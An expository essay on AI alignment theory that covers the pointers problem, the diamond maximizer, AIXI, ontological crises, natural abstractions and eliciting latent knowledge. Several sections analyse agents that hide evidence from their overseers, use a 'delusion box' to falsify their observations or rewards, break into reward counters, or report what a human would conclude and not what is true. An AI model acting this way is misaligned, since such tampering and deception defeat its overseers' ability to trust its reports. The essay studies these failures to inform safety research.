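Together with S, it implies that the paper is white, but it does not imply this on its own. So every sentence passes the test, including nonsense that has the grammar of a statement. Ayer revised the principle in 1946, and Alonzo Church soon showed that the new version was almost as permissive. *Logical Positivism* describes increasingly subtle versions that risked being vague, excluding everything interesting, or allowing anything.

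### The implied invisible

Even if the claim about the colonists has meaning, one still needs a reason to believe it. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the reason comes from laws that people have tested elsewhere. He begins with a photon, a particle of light, sent out into empty space. Physicists have a great deal of evidence for laws on which energy does not simply disappear. Those laws imply that the photon continues to exist after it can no longer affect us. If the laws *L* imply a claim *E*, then

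P(E) ≥ P(L),

so someone who is 99 per cent confident in the laws must be at least 99 per cent confident that the photon does not vanish at the horizon. They need no separate test of *E*.

Yudkowsky contrasts this "implied invisible" with the "additional invisible". Someone who believes, without evidence, that the photon hit a speck of dust on its way out has added an event that the laws don't imply. His argument therefore doesn't justify every belief in things that nobody can detect.

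A critic can propose laws identical to ours except that things vanish at the horizon. Both sets of laws make the same predictions about everything we will ever observe, so we cannot use evidence to choose between them, just as we could not tell an apricot from a screen using one camera image. Yudkowsky appeals to simplicity, using Solomonoff's idea that each extra bit in a program halves its prior probability. If the rule about vanishing takes 20 bits to state, the ordinary laws start with an advantage of 2²⁰ to 1, about a million to one. Adding stars or colonists does not lengthen the program if the same equations describe them.

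Yudkowsky says that the probability belongs to the laws and the photon's survival only follows from them, so it is not quite right to put the argument in terms of priors about the photon. This is a fair description of how physicists reason, but it still requires a prior, because without a preference for simpler laws we would have no reason to believe the ones that imply the photon survives. In this case the preference is easy to defend, because a horizon is relative to an observer. The crew would notice nothing special as they crossed ours, and if things vanished at horizons, Earth would vanish at theirs. A law that destroyed things at the horizon would therefore have to specify whose horizon counted.

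In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky adds an account of how people on Earth can refer to the ship. They saw the shipyard, the shipyard produced the ship, and the ship went over the horizon. Most causal theories of reference follow a chain from a word back to its cause, but Yudkowsky also lets the chain run forward from a cause to an effect that nobody will see.

### Whether every belief has to pay rent

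Yudkowsky had earlier advised his readers to make their beliefs "pay rent" in anticipated experiences, and to discard any that don't. He suggested asking what each belief predicts or, better, what it rules out. A belief that rules out no experience is "floating", connected at most to other floating beliefs. The belief that the colonists are still alive seems to fail this test.

But the same advice includes beliefs that predict something only in combination with others. In his example, someone drops a bowling ball from a building 120 metres high. They believe that gravity accelerates falling things by 9.8 metres per second every second. Neither belief is itself an expectation of any experience, but together they imply that the ball will land after

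t = √(2 × 120 / 9.8) ≈ 4.9 seconds,

so the person should hear a crash about five seconds after letting go. Yudkowsky also says explicitly that it would be a mistake to accept only beliefs that are themselves expectations of experience.

So the two positions are consistent if the requirement to rule out some experience applies to a theory as a whole, but not if it applies to every single belief, as the slogan suggests when taken literally. The first reading is better, and it is close to Quine's claim that we test our beliefs together. The laws of physics rule out many experiences, and the belief about the colonists comes with them without further assumptions. This reading still excludes the beliefs that Yudkowsky wanted to exclude, since dropping them would leave every prediction and every well-tested law unchanged.

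### Wentworth's pointers problem

If people can meaningfully care about things they will never observe, a machine meant to help them needs to learn what those things are. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI that tries to learn someone's values by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If some show mass graves, probably from news broadcasts, the person ranks that world low, and the AI may learn only to keep mass graves out of the news.

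Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, describes the person as someone with a model of the world who chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is. A simple causal diagram has three parts:

news pictures ← killing → utility

The killing is a latent variable. It affects what the pictures show, and it determines the utility, but no arrow runs from the pictures to the utility. Suppose the utility is −100 if the killing is happening and 0 if it isn't. The person starts with a probability of 0.1 that it is happening, and thinks that the news would show graves half the time if it were, and never if it weren't. When the news shows no graves, the probability of killing falls to

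(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.053,

and the person's expected utility is about −5.3. If the killing is in fact happening and the news is about to show it, an AI could do any of these things:

| What the AI does | What the news shows | The person's estimate | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Graves | −100 | −100 |
| Hides the graves | No graves | −5.3 | −100 |
| Stops the killing | No graves | −5.3 | 0 |

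An AI that tries to raise the person's estimate of utility has no reason to prefer stopping the killing to hiding it. The person wants the AI to raise the actual utility, but that depends on a variable in the person's model, and the AI may not share that model. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is to find out what, if anything, the latent variables in one model correspond to in the world or in another model.

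He names three difficulties. One is that a latent variable may have no counterpart. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world or in an accurate model of it matches that variable. At the other extreme, trees are a pattern in the world that even an alien could recognise, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. Many of the things people care about probably lie between ghosts and trees.

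A person may also never estimate the variable. People value the happiness of strangers they will never think about. This is possible because choosing between actions requires only a comparison. If total utility is a sum over many people,

U = u(X₁) + u(X₂) + u(X₃) + …,

and an action affects only the third person, one can decide by comparing values of u(X₃) and ignoring the rest. But then the choice reveals nothing about how much the chooser values the others, so an AI that watches someone's behaviour may never learn that they care about strangers at all.

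Finally, even a perfect reasoner may be unable to work out the variable's value from the data. A video of a tree doesn't show the position of every atom, and a photograph of a smile may not show whether the person is happy. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to have had a good life, and there may be no surviving evidence of whether they did.

### Demski's clarifications

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates several problems that readers had treated as one. People cannot evaluate whole worlds, so it is unclear what a better evaluation by their own standards would be. Their behaviour also fits many different values. The same choices could come from someone who values *u* and always picks the best option, or from someone who values −*u* and always picks the worst. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that preferring simpler explanations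 doesn't solve this. But he thinks Wentworth was mainly concerned with the mismatch between two models.

Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes several symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. With five symptoms, a model with one hidden cause has five links, while a model that connects every pair of symptoms has ten. The first is simpler to use even if the hidden cause doesn't exist. A latent variable can therefore be a convenient tool or a claim about what exists, and people may care about it without having decided which.

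Suppose an AI has a more detailed model of the world than people do, with no variable for depression, and people ask it to cure depression. It shouldn't aim to convince them that depression is gone, nor should it discard its better model and use theirs. Wentworth proposes looking for a good translation between the two models. Demski worries that there may not be one, and proposes instead that the AI should use models that, according to people's own beliefs, track what they care about. On this standard, people must expect the AI's estimates to match the truth, rather than their own estimates. For example, someone may already trust an outstanding psychiatrist more than themselves to judge how depressed they are.

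This is a better aim than agreement with people's current opinions, because an AI could achieve agreement by deceiving them. But it still depends on people's beliefs about which judges are reliable, and an AI could manipulate those too. Demski treats manipulation as a further problem and does not claim to have solved it.

He also improves the example of the ghosts. Learning that there are no ghosts may create a problem even though it means that no ghost is unhappy. Suppose a society justifies honesty, hard work and not killing relatives by saying that these please its ancestors' ghosts. If its members learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep these values without the old explanation, abandon them, or try to work out which they would have held anyway. They might not trust their first reaction. An AI would then have to help them decide what to value, and could not simply look up the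 answer in their old beliefs. A change in physical theory can create a similar mismatch within a single machine.

### Whether English is enough

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that a capable AI will understand ordinary English. If it knows what people mean by "happy" or "genocide", people can identify the right variable in its model by saying the word. Another critic later added that language models already do this. Someone can ask a robot to pass the butter without defining butter, and the robot picks up the dish on the table.

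This objection has become stronger since 2020. Language models now interpret everyday requests well, and if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the models' words refer to the same things as ours because they come from the same linguistic community. For concepts like butter, the first of Wentworth's difficulties may rarely arise in practice.

Wentworth replied that an AI can understand a request without acting on it. Suppose developers train an AI to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power plant. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still produce a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. His critic answered that this is a problem of motivation, not of finding the concept, since an alien might come to understand human happiness perfectly through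 conversation and still not care about it. Wentworth said that the two problems cannot be neatly separated, because to train an AI to pursue a concept, people must specify it well enough for the training to reward that concept and nothing else.

The critic seems right to distinguish understanding a goal from having it. But this distinction makes the objection less reassuring, because an AI that understands the word "genocide" could use that understanding either to stop the killing or to keep it out of the pictures. Understanding English also doesn't help when a goal refers to something that doesn't exist. An AI could understand what people mean by the happiness of their ancestors' ghosts, and there would still be nothing in the world for it to improve.

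## An agent told to make diamonds

Happiness and genocide are hard to define, so when an AI gets either concept wrong, the fault may lie in the definition. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, avoids this problem by choosing a goal that can be defined in physical terms. The task is to write a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible if run on an unrealistically powerful computer. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's score is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

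An early version of the definition seems to have given each carbon atom three carbon neighbours, until a reader asked whether it should be four. An agent following that version would have made graphite, in which each atom has three. Yudkowsky thought that nobody knew how to write the program even with the mistake corrected. If he was right, the complexity of human values is not the only reason it is hard to give a machine the goal one intends.

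### An agent that considers every program

The standard model of an agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. At each step AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation, which includes a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that, given its actions so far, would have printed exactly the observations it has received. It weights them as Solomonoff did, so that each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The probability of the next observation, *o*, is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs predicting it. If *h* is the history so far, the value of an action *a* is

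V(h, a) = Σₒ P(o | h, a) × [r(o) + max V(hao, a′)],

where r(o) is the reward contained in the observation, and the maximum is over the next action, a′. AIXI works this out for every possible future up to some horizon and takes the action with the highest value. Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal in the sense of maximising expected reward, but no computer could run it.

A designer can replace r(o) with any other function of the observations, such as the number of red pixels in a webcam image, but has nothing to replace it with that would represent the amount of diamond. The designer knows the meaning only of a program's output, because the output has to match the signal from the webcam. One program may contain a detailed model of every atom in the room, in a format nobody can read. Another may simulate a distant universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and chooses to predict the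 webcam's signal. These programs are so different that no general rule could search both for diamonds.

Asking for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, since the easiest way to get them is to put a screen in front of the webcam. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, which give a value to each possible history of interaction. They have to decide how to treat programs that stop predicting partway through, which can leave the probabilities of all possible next observations adding up to only 0.97, for example. One interpretation is that the agent has a 3 per cent chance of dying. Their extension allows many more goals, but a history contains only actions and observations, so two worlds with the same history and different amounts of diamond still get the same value.

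### The delusion box

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, as if it were playing a video game. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and so are its camera and wires. In Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the world's signals pass through a "delusion box" on their way to the agent, which can program the box to change them into anything. Ring and Orseau consider four agents modelled on AIXI that differ mainly in their utility functions.

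| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum, 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Writes those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Writes a sequence that is easy to predict |
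| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Mostly leaves the box alone |

Neither agent needs to be certain that the box exists before using it. If the reinforcement-learning agent expects an average reward of *r̄* without the box, it will use the box by the time its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r̄). With an average reward of 0.6, that is about 71 per cent. The goal-seeking agent may act on a much lower probability. Suppose that three observations would show that it has reached its goal, but getting them without the box would take ten actions. It will then use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is more than 1 in 128 (2^(3−10) = 1/128).

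The reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer observe the world. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended, because it would learn little about the environment behind the box from the box's output. But an agent with that utility function would study diamonds rather than make them.

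In a further version, the environment can rewrite the agent's program. The reinforcement-learning agent then behaves much like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can collect the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results rather than fully proving them.

### Judging plans by the present goal

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that plans by applying its current utility function to the future it predicts for each plan. Suppose one plan would make ten diamonds and earn a reward of 10, while another would break into the reward counter and set it to 1,000. An agent that tries to maximise the counter will break in. If Dewey's agent has a utility function that counts diamonds, it will make the diamonds, because it scores that plan at ten and the break-in at zero. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes this as a solution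 to the "easy problem of wireheading", where wireheading means obtaining reward by interfering with whatever delivers it.

The designer still has to write a function that counts diamonds. In Dewey's formulas, as in Wyeth and Hutter's, it applies to histories of actions and observations, so an agent with a delusion box could again write the history it wanted. Dewey also let the agent be uncertain about its utility function and learn it from evidence. Such an agent gives a history the value

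Σ P(U | h) U(h),

where the sum runs over every candidate utility function U. This leaves open what should count as evidence for one candidate over another.

According to *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, an agent that learns its goal from observations can never distinguish the message from what it is about. If people send a large reward whenever a diamond is on the table, the agent may conclude that they value diamonds or that they value sending the reward. Both hypotheses predict every reward so far, so the rewards cannot change the odds between them.

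Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, list three things a designer would have to supply before an agent could learn a utility function over states of the world: a format for those states, a prior over utility functions, and a model of how the true utility function relates to what the agent observes. They credit Tom Everitt and Hutter with showing that in some cases an agent can treat reward as evidence about its utility function and not as the thing to maximise, which supplies the third. The designer still has to supply the other two, and AIXI's programs have no format for states of the world.

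### Utility on a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, begins with the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares how they are. He judges their happiness from his model of the house rather than from what he can see, so a film of happy dogs would not satisfy him. He proposes that an artificial agent should likewise first infer a model of its environment, then calculate utility from the state of that model.

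His main example is a tiny world with three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each true or false. At every step, *v* takes the old value of *r*, and *r* takes the old value of *s*. The new value of *s* is true if *r* and *v* differed and false if they matched, except that one time in a hundred the result is reversed. The agent sees *s* and *v* but not *r*, and can overwrite what it sees. It scores 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed".

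The agent has to discover that such a variable exists. Without errors, the visible pair goes through a cycle of seven steps. In that cycle, (true, false) is followed once by (false, false) and once by (true, true). Since the same visible pair has different successors, something unseen must also affect which pair comes next. The shortest model that fits has one hidden variable, and the agent attaches its utility to that variable.

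This agent will not use its delusion box. As long as it watches *s*, it knows what *r* will be one step later. If it overwrites its observations, it must rely on its model alone, and the chance of getting through 70 steps without an error in *s* is 0.99⁷⁰, or just under one half. Its guesses about *r* would drift towards chance, and so would its score. Hibbard's general explanation is that such agents avoid deluding themselves because they need accurate estimates of the world to score well. He notes that in a world without randomness, an agent that had learned the model would no longer need to observe the world.

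Hibbard's solution relies on the phrase "the environment variable that is not observed", which picks out exactly one variable because he built a world with exactly one. For an agent whose goal is that John Smith is healthy, he suggests that designers supply descriptions and photographs of Smith, and assumes that some algorithm will match these to the right part of the learned model. That algorithm would have to solve most of what Wentworth calls the pointers problem. The model must also be accurate, as Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, where he imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

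### What the examples leave open

Designers could try to define the goal by example, in terms of the states of the agent's model. Taylor and colleagues imagine a person putting a sandwich in a room while the agent watches. The agent records its model's current state, *G*, and from then on tries to keep the world in a state similar to *G*. It compares states using a summary φ of each, and the utility of a state *S* is minus the distance between φ(S) and φ(G). If the summary keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, it should distinguish a real sandwich from a photograph of one, because moving the camera would expose the photograph.

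But it may not distinguish a real sandwich from a complete virtual reality that the agent has connected to its own inputs, since both predict the same observations whatever the agent does next. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring the summary to change slowly. Just before the agent enters the virtual reality, it could still look at the empty table, so its state differs sharply from *G*. If the summary can only change slowly, the state just after must also differ from *G*. They think this is worth exploring, but nobody had yet turned it into a working method.

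*Stable Pointers to Value II* raises an objection that applies even to a perfect model. Suppose people label some situations as successful bridge-building and others as failures, and the agent learns a rule that sorts the states of its model accordingly. The rule "situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system" will always fit at least as well as "situations in which someone has built a bridge". Adding examples of fakes doesn't help, because the unwanted rule agrees with whatever label people give them. The post's suggested remedy is to ask people to judge imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. This would require the agent to describe its model in terms people understand.

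Watching the finished agent may not reveal which rule it learned. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes utility functions over environment states, observations, internal states and actions, and argues that behaviour usually fits more than one kind. If Alice refuses a perfect virtual reality, she may value the real world, or she may intensely dislike the observation of entering a simulation. The first explanation is simpler, which favours it but doesn't prove it. Behaviour reveals even less when an agent has never discovered how to fool its sensors, because it will act the same way whether it values diamonds or the sight of them.

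### Following the arrows back from the picture

AIXI's programs have no labelled parts. A designer could instead allow only hypotheses written as causal models, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. Hibbard's agent learned a network of this kind. The designer could then define the goal as "the cause of these pictures of diamonds" and have the agent follow the arrows back from the camera.

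One obstacle is the distality problem, which the frog example also raises. The causes of a picture include the diamond, the light leaving it, the electrical activity in the camera's sensor, and the person who put the diamond on the table. A causal model includes all of these but doesn't determine which one the designer meant. Another obstacle is that the network that best predicts the pictures might work by simulating some other program, which would leave the diamonds as hard to find as before.

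Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out a stranger difficulty. A sufficiently advanced agent may consider that distant superintelligences could run many simulations of agents exactly like it. If it cannot tell whether it is simulated, the most probable cause of its pictures may be a machine those superintelligences control. They could then influence what it pursues.

Designers could have the agent ask its programmers whenever several causes fit. This seems better than letting it pursue a mixture of those causes, but the agent must then find its programmers in its own model, and "programmer" is another word it has to connect to something.

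### Kosoy's goals about computations

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has tried to avoid sensory data altogether. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she introduced in 2021, a hypothesis describes a physical universe and what various programs would output. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which of those programs the universe is running. The agent's utility depends only on which programs are running. Its own program is one of them, so the agent has to locate itself in the universe and doesn't give its own inputs special status.

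A program that adds two numbers gives the same output whether the computer consists of classical atoms or quantum fields, so a goal about programs can still apply when the agent's theory of physics changes. The proposal is harder to apply to diamonds, because a lump of diamond is not obviously a computation. A designer could choose a program that simulates a lattice of carbon atoms, but then a computer running the simulation would satisfy the goal and a real diamond might not. In the original framework, running an extra program also never makes things worse, so a designer could not directly specify a goal of preventing a computation, such as a simulation of someone in pain.

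### When the carbon atoms disappear

Suppose designers make the agent's model readable by fixing its format in advance. They know the physics of about 1900, when it was reasonable to think of atoms as basic units. All the agent's hypotheses describe universes made of such atoms. A carbon atom is written as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts objects of type 6 whose list contains exactly four other objects of type 6.

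The agent then carries out experiments whose results only nuclear and quantum physics explain. None of its hypotheses describes a universe with protons in it. In the simplest hypothesis that still fits the data, the agent lives in a universe of basic atoms, where an enormous computer, also made of atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent concludes that it is seeing a simulation, and it tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside the simulation.

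Letting the agent consider nuclear physics doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose it gives nuclear physics a probability of 0.999999 and the universe of basic atoms the remaining one in a million. A nuclear universe contains no objects of type 6, so the utility function returns zero there whatever the agent does.

| Plan | Diamond if physics is nuclear | Diamond if atoms are basic | Expected amount the agent counts |
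|---|---|---|---|
| Build a diamond factory | 1,000 tonnes | None | 0 |
| Signal to the world outside the supposed simulation | None | 1 gram | 0.000001 grams |

The agent chooses to send the signal. It behaves as if it cared only about diamonds made of basic carbon atoms, even though its designers would have been delighted with the factory.

Intuitively, the agent should conclude that it has learned what carbon atoms are, not that none exist. It should replace "object of type 6" with "nucleus containing six protons" and keep counting. The rebinding problem is to state a general procedure for doing this. The problem would arise long before an agent discovered new physics, because a practical agent would use different descriptions for different tasks, such as wings for designing an aeroplane and atoms for chemistry. Any improvement in how it describes solids could disconnect its goal from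 the variable the goal used to refer to.

A designer who knows roughly how the new model will describe matter could specify diamond with a search instead of a name. The search might look for things made of six of one kind of part and six of another, each bonded to four similar things around it, and the agent could rerun it whenever the model changes. Newman's objection limits such descriptions, because a pattern of relations is informative only if the relations are restricted to real ones. *Stable Pointers to Value II* suggests relearning the rule for the goal from the original labelled examples after each change. This also needs no new labels, but it brings back the rule about what people labelled.

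Rebinding can also require a judgement about values. Carbon-14 has six protons and eight neutrons. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it is radioactive and slowly turns into nitrogen. The old goal didn't distinguish carbon-14 from other carbon, so it doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts in full. People face a similar question about chimpanzees once they think of a person as a collection of mental abilities, only some of which chimpanzees have.

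People do seem to cope with such changes. They learned that they are made of atoms and went on caring about one another. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* takes this as some evidence that AI systems might cope too. It also describes Alice, who learns that the world has four spatial dimensions when her utility function covers only three. She might decide that she has infinite utility, or she might reconsider what she wants. Knowing that people can reconsider in this way doesn't tell a designer how to program an AI system to do it.

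### De Blanc's translation

An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology and its goal no longer applies. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) offers a procedure for simple cases. De Blanc notes that AIXI never has a crisis, because its possible inputs stay the same whatever it learns. He rejects that solution because people want the agent to change the world, not its inputs.

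His method looks for a translation, φ, that gives each state of the new model a probability of corresponding to each state of the old one. The utility of a new state is then

U_new(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U_old(old state).

To choose φ, the method also needs a translation in the opposite direction. It searches for the pair that makes each model best at reproducing the other's predictions, both about sensor readings and about the effects of actions. It measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* by

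D(p, q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

which is zero when they are the same.

Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond" with a utility of 1 and "rock" with a utility of 0. A sensor reports a sparkle with probability 0.9 for diamond and 0.1 for rock. The agent can only wait, which changes nothing. The new model also has two states, labelled A and B, with sparkle probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If the method pairs A with rock and B with diamond, every prediction agrees and the mismatch is zero. If it pairs them the other way round, each state contributes

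0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

in each direction, for a total of about 7.03. The method therefore chooses the pairing that gives A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1, without using the labels.

Now add a third state to the new model, C, in which a screen shows a diamond. It too sparkles with probability 0.9 and stays as it is. Two old states cannot represent three new ones without some mismatch. The best translation pairs both B and C with "diamond", for a mismatch of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Pairing the screen with "rock" raises the mismatch to more than 3.1, because the sensor predictions disagree as well. The method therefore gives the screen a utility of 1. An action that exposed the screen would count against this translation, but an agent with a good enough delusion box would have no such action.

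De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent at first thinks the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. The best of ten runs matched the right-hand end in the old model to the right-hand end in the new one, and divided the middle of the five positions about equally between the middle two of the four, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

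### Whether learners find the same variables

Rebinding would be easier if an agent's old model, its new model and people's models all contained a variable for diamond. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of learners in the same world will form many of the same high-level concepts. It resembles Lewis's idea that some properties are natural, but it is a prediction about what learners will do.

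In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result about variables they call natural latents. Take measurements X₁ from one half of a crystal and X₂ from the other. A variable such as "what the crystal is made of" is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Once one knows the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- X₁ alone is enough to determine the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

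Suppose one agent's model has a variable M that meets the second condition, and another agent's model has a variable N that meets the first. M is then a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Given N, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of M calculated from X₁ gives no information about the value calculated from X₂. But these are the same value, so N must determine it, and anyone who knows N can work out M. If both variables meet both conditions, each agent can translate in either direction. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when the conditions do, and that no weaker conditions guarantee a translation without further assumptions.

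The theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. It also does not show whether the things people care about meet its conditions. Diamond is a promising candidate, more so than happiness, because a small chip is enough to identify the material. But if X₁ and X₂ are images from two cameras rather than pieces of the crystal, the variable that both images determine may be "whatever makes the cameras show a diamond", which includes a good enough pair of screens placed in front of them.

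A forum post titled *Half-baked idea* suggests, more modestly, that learners need not all agree, because people mostly care about things they can handle in ordinary ways, such as chairs and boxes. An AI could then search its model for variables that behave like things people can push, carry or walk towards. A commenter replied that the search might sometimes pick out atoms or cells. The post leaves open how to limit the complexity of the models, and without a limit an AI could find any number of suitable objects.

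### What the identifiability theorems assume

Statisticians ask a related question about whether data can determine the latent variables that produced them. Suppose latent variables *z* produce observations *o* through a function *g*, so that *o* = *g*(*z*). The variables are identifiable if every model that fits unlimited data recovers the same ones, apart from harmless changes of order or scale.

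Often they aren't. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and follow the standard bell curve. Then

y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent and also follow the standard bell curve. A model built on y₁ and y₂ fits exactly the same data, though each of its variables is a mixture of the real ones. If *g* only adds variables with fixed weights, the problem disappears as long as at most one variable follows the bell curve. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that for more general functions there are always infinitely many solutions. Francesco Locatello and colleagues drew the practical conclusion in 2019, after training more than 12,000 models, that no method can reliably recover separate latent variables from unlabelled data without assumptions about the model and the data.

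Later theorems assume the model has more information. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved in 2020 that a model can recover the variables if it also observes a factor that changes their distribution, such as the time or place of each measurement. The variables must be independent of one another given that factor, and must respond to it in sufficiently different ways. For *n* variables, each with a distribution described by *k* numbers, the factor must take at least *nk* + 1 different values. For two variables with bell-shaped distributions whose means and spreads change, that is at least five.

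Causal representation learning studies latent variables that affect one another. Here the extra information usually comes from interventions, which set or disturb one variable at a time. In 2023 Chandler Squires and colleagues proved that when all the relations are linear, one intervention on each latent variable is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. The same year, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues studied nonlinear relations, and their general result requires two different interventions on each variable.

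These theorems leave two problems unsolved for an agent told to make diamonds. They recover the latent variables without labels, so a designer still has to discover which one is diamond. They also typically assume that different states of the latent variables produce different observations, but a diamond and a perfect image of one on a screen in front of the camera produce the same observations. The theorems therefore help an agent whose sensors are good enough to tell its hypotheses apart, but they don't cover an agent that has learned to control its sensors.

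### Evidence from trained networks

Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that as neural networks improve, the similarities they assign between inputs converge, even when some networks learn from images and others from text. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's vectors for passages into another's, without any examples of the same passage encoded by both models. The translated vectors had a similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Such translation would be impossible if each model arranged its concepts in its own arbitrary way.

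Other results suggest that the agreement is looser. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores on common measures for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the same items were still close neighbours in different networks. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues showed that two networks can draw the same picture of a skull using quite different internal structures. In one, changing a single number opened and closed the mouth, whereas similar changes in the other distorted the whole picture.

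A designer would also need to find the diamond variable. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity down into many separate features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders on the same part of the same language model, using the same data but different random starting values. Only about 30 per cent of the features matched. The mismatch comes from the tool and not the language model, but it means that a feature labelled "diamond" could depend partly on chance.

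The evidence closest to Yudkowsky's problem comes from models of matter. In late 2025 Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty networks trained on molecules, materials and proteins. The better networks represented familiar kinds of structure in similar ways. For structures very different from their training data, nearly all the networks' representations contained little information. An agent that turned as much matter as possible into diamond would soon be working with arrangements of atoms unlike anything in its training data. In those cases, agreement among networks about ordinary crystals is weak evidence that the agent's variable for diamond still tracks diamond.

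## The vault and the camera

Suppose the diamond already exists and an AI only has to keep it safe. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery that could stop even a very skilled thief. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI does.

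The AI uses a predictor to work out what the camera will show next, based on what it has recorded so far and a possible sequence of actions. A search procedure then looks for a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly. People can understand some of these plans, such as closing a door when a thief approaches. Other plans are so complicated that people can judge them only by the video. One of those might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens. This resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box but is cruder.

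Christiano and colleagues favour installing more cameras but don't want to depend on them. A capable enough system might find a plan that fools every camera, and it is dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from your own security system. They would rather ask the AI what happened. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will keep the camera showing a diamond, its calculations must reflect the screen. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI to report such facts, which are latent for the people asking because the camera doesn't show them.

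### Two ways to answer a question

To get answers in words, designers could give the predictor a second output, called a reporter, that can use the predictor's internal calculations. They would train the reporter on cases that people can judge, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and its attempts at tampering are obvious. They would then hope that the reporter kept answering correctly when a stronger AI made plans that nobody could follow.

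Training could produce a reporter that Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. Suppose the predictor's model records what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and says which of these places contains it. Training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

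| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty stand | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tapes a child's drawing of it to the lens | A drawing | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and installs a perfect screen | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

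A common way to score a reporter is to add up −ln *p* over the training cases, where *p* is the probability it gave to the answer people marked as correct. Lower totals are better. If both reporters give that answer a probability of 0.99 in each of 1,000 cases, both total 1,000 × 0.01005, or about 10. These cases therefore give no reason to prefer either reporter, just as camera images that fit both an apricot and a screen give no reason to choose between those two explanations.

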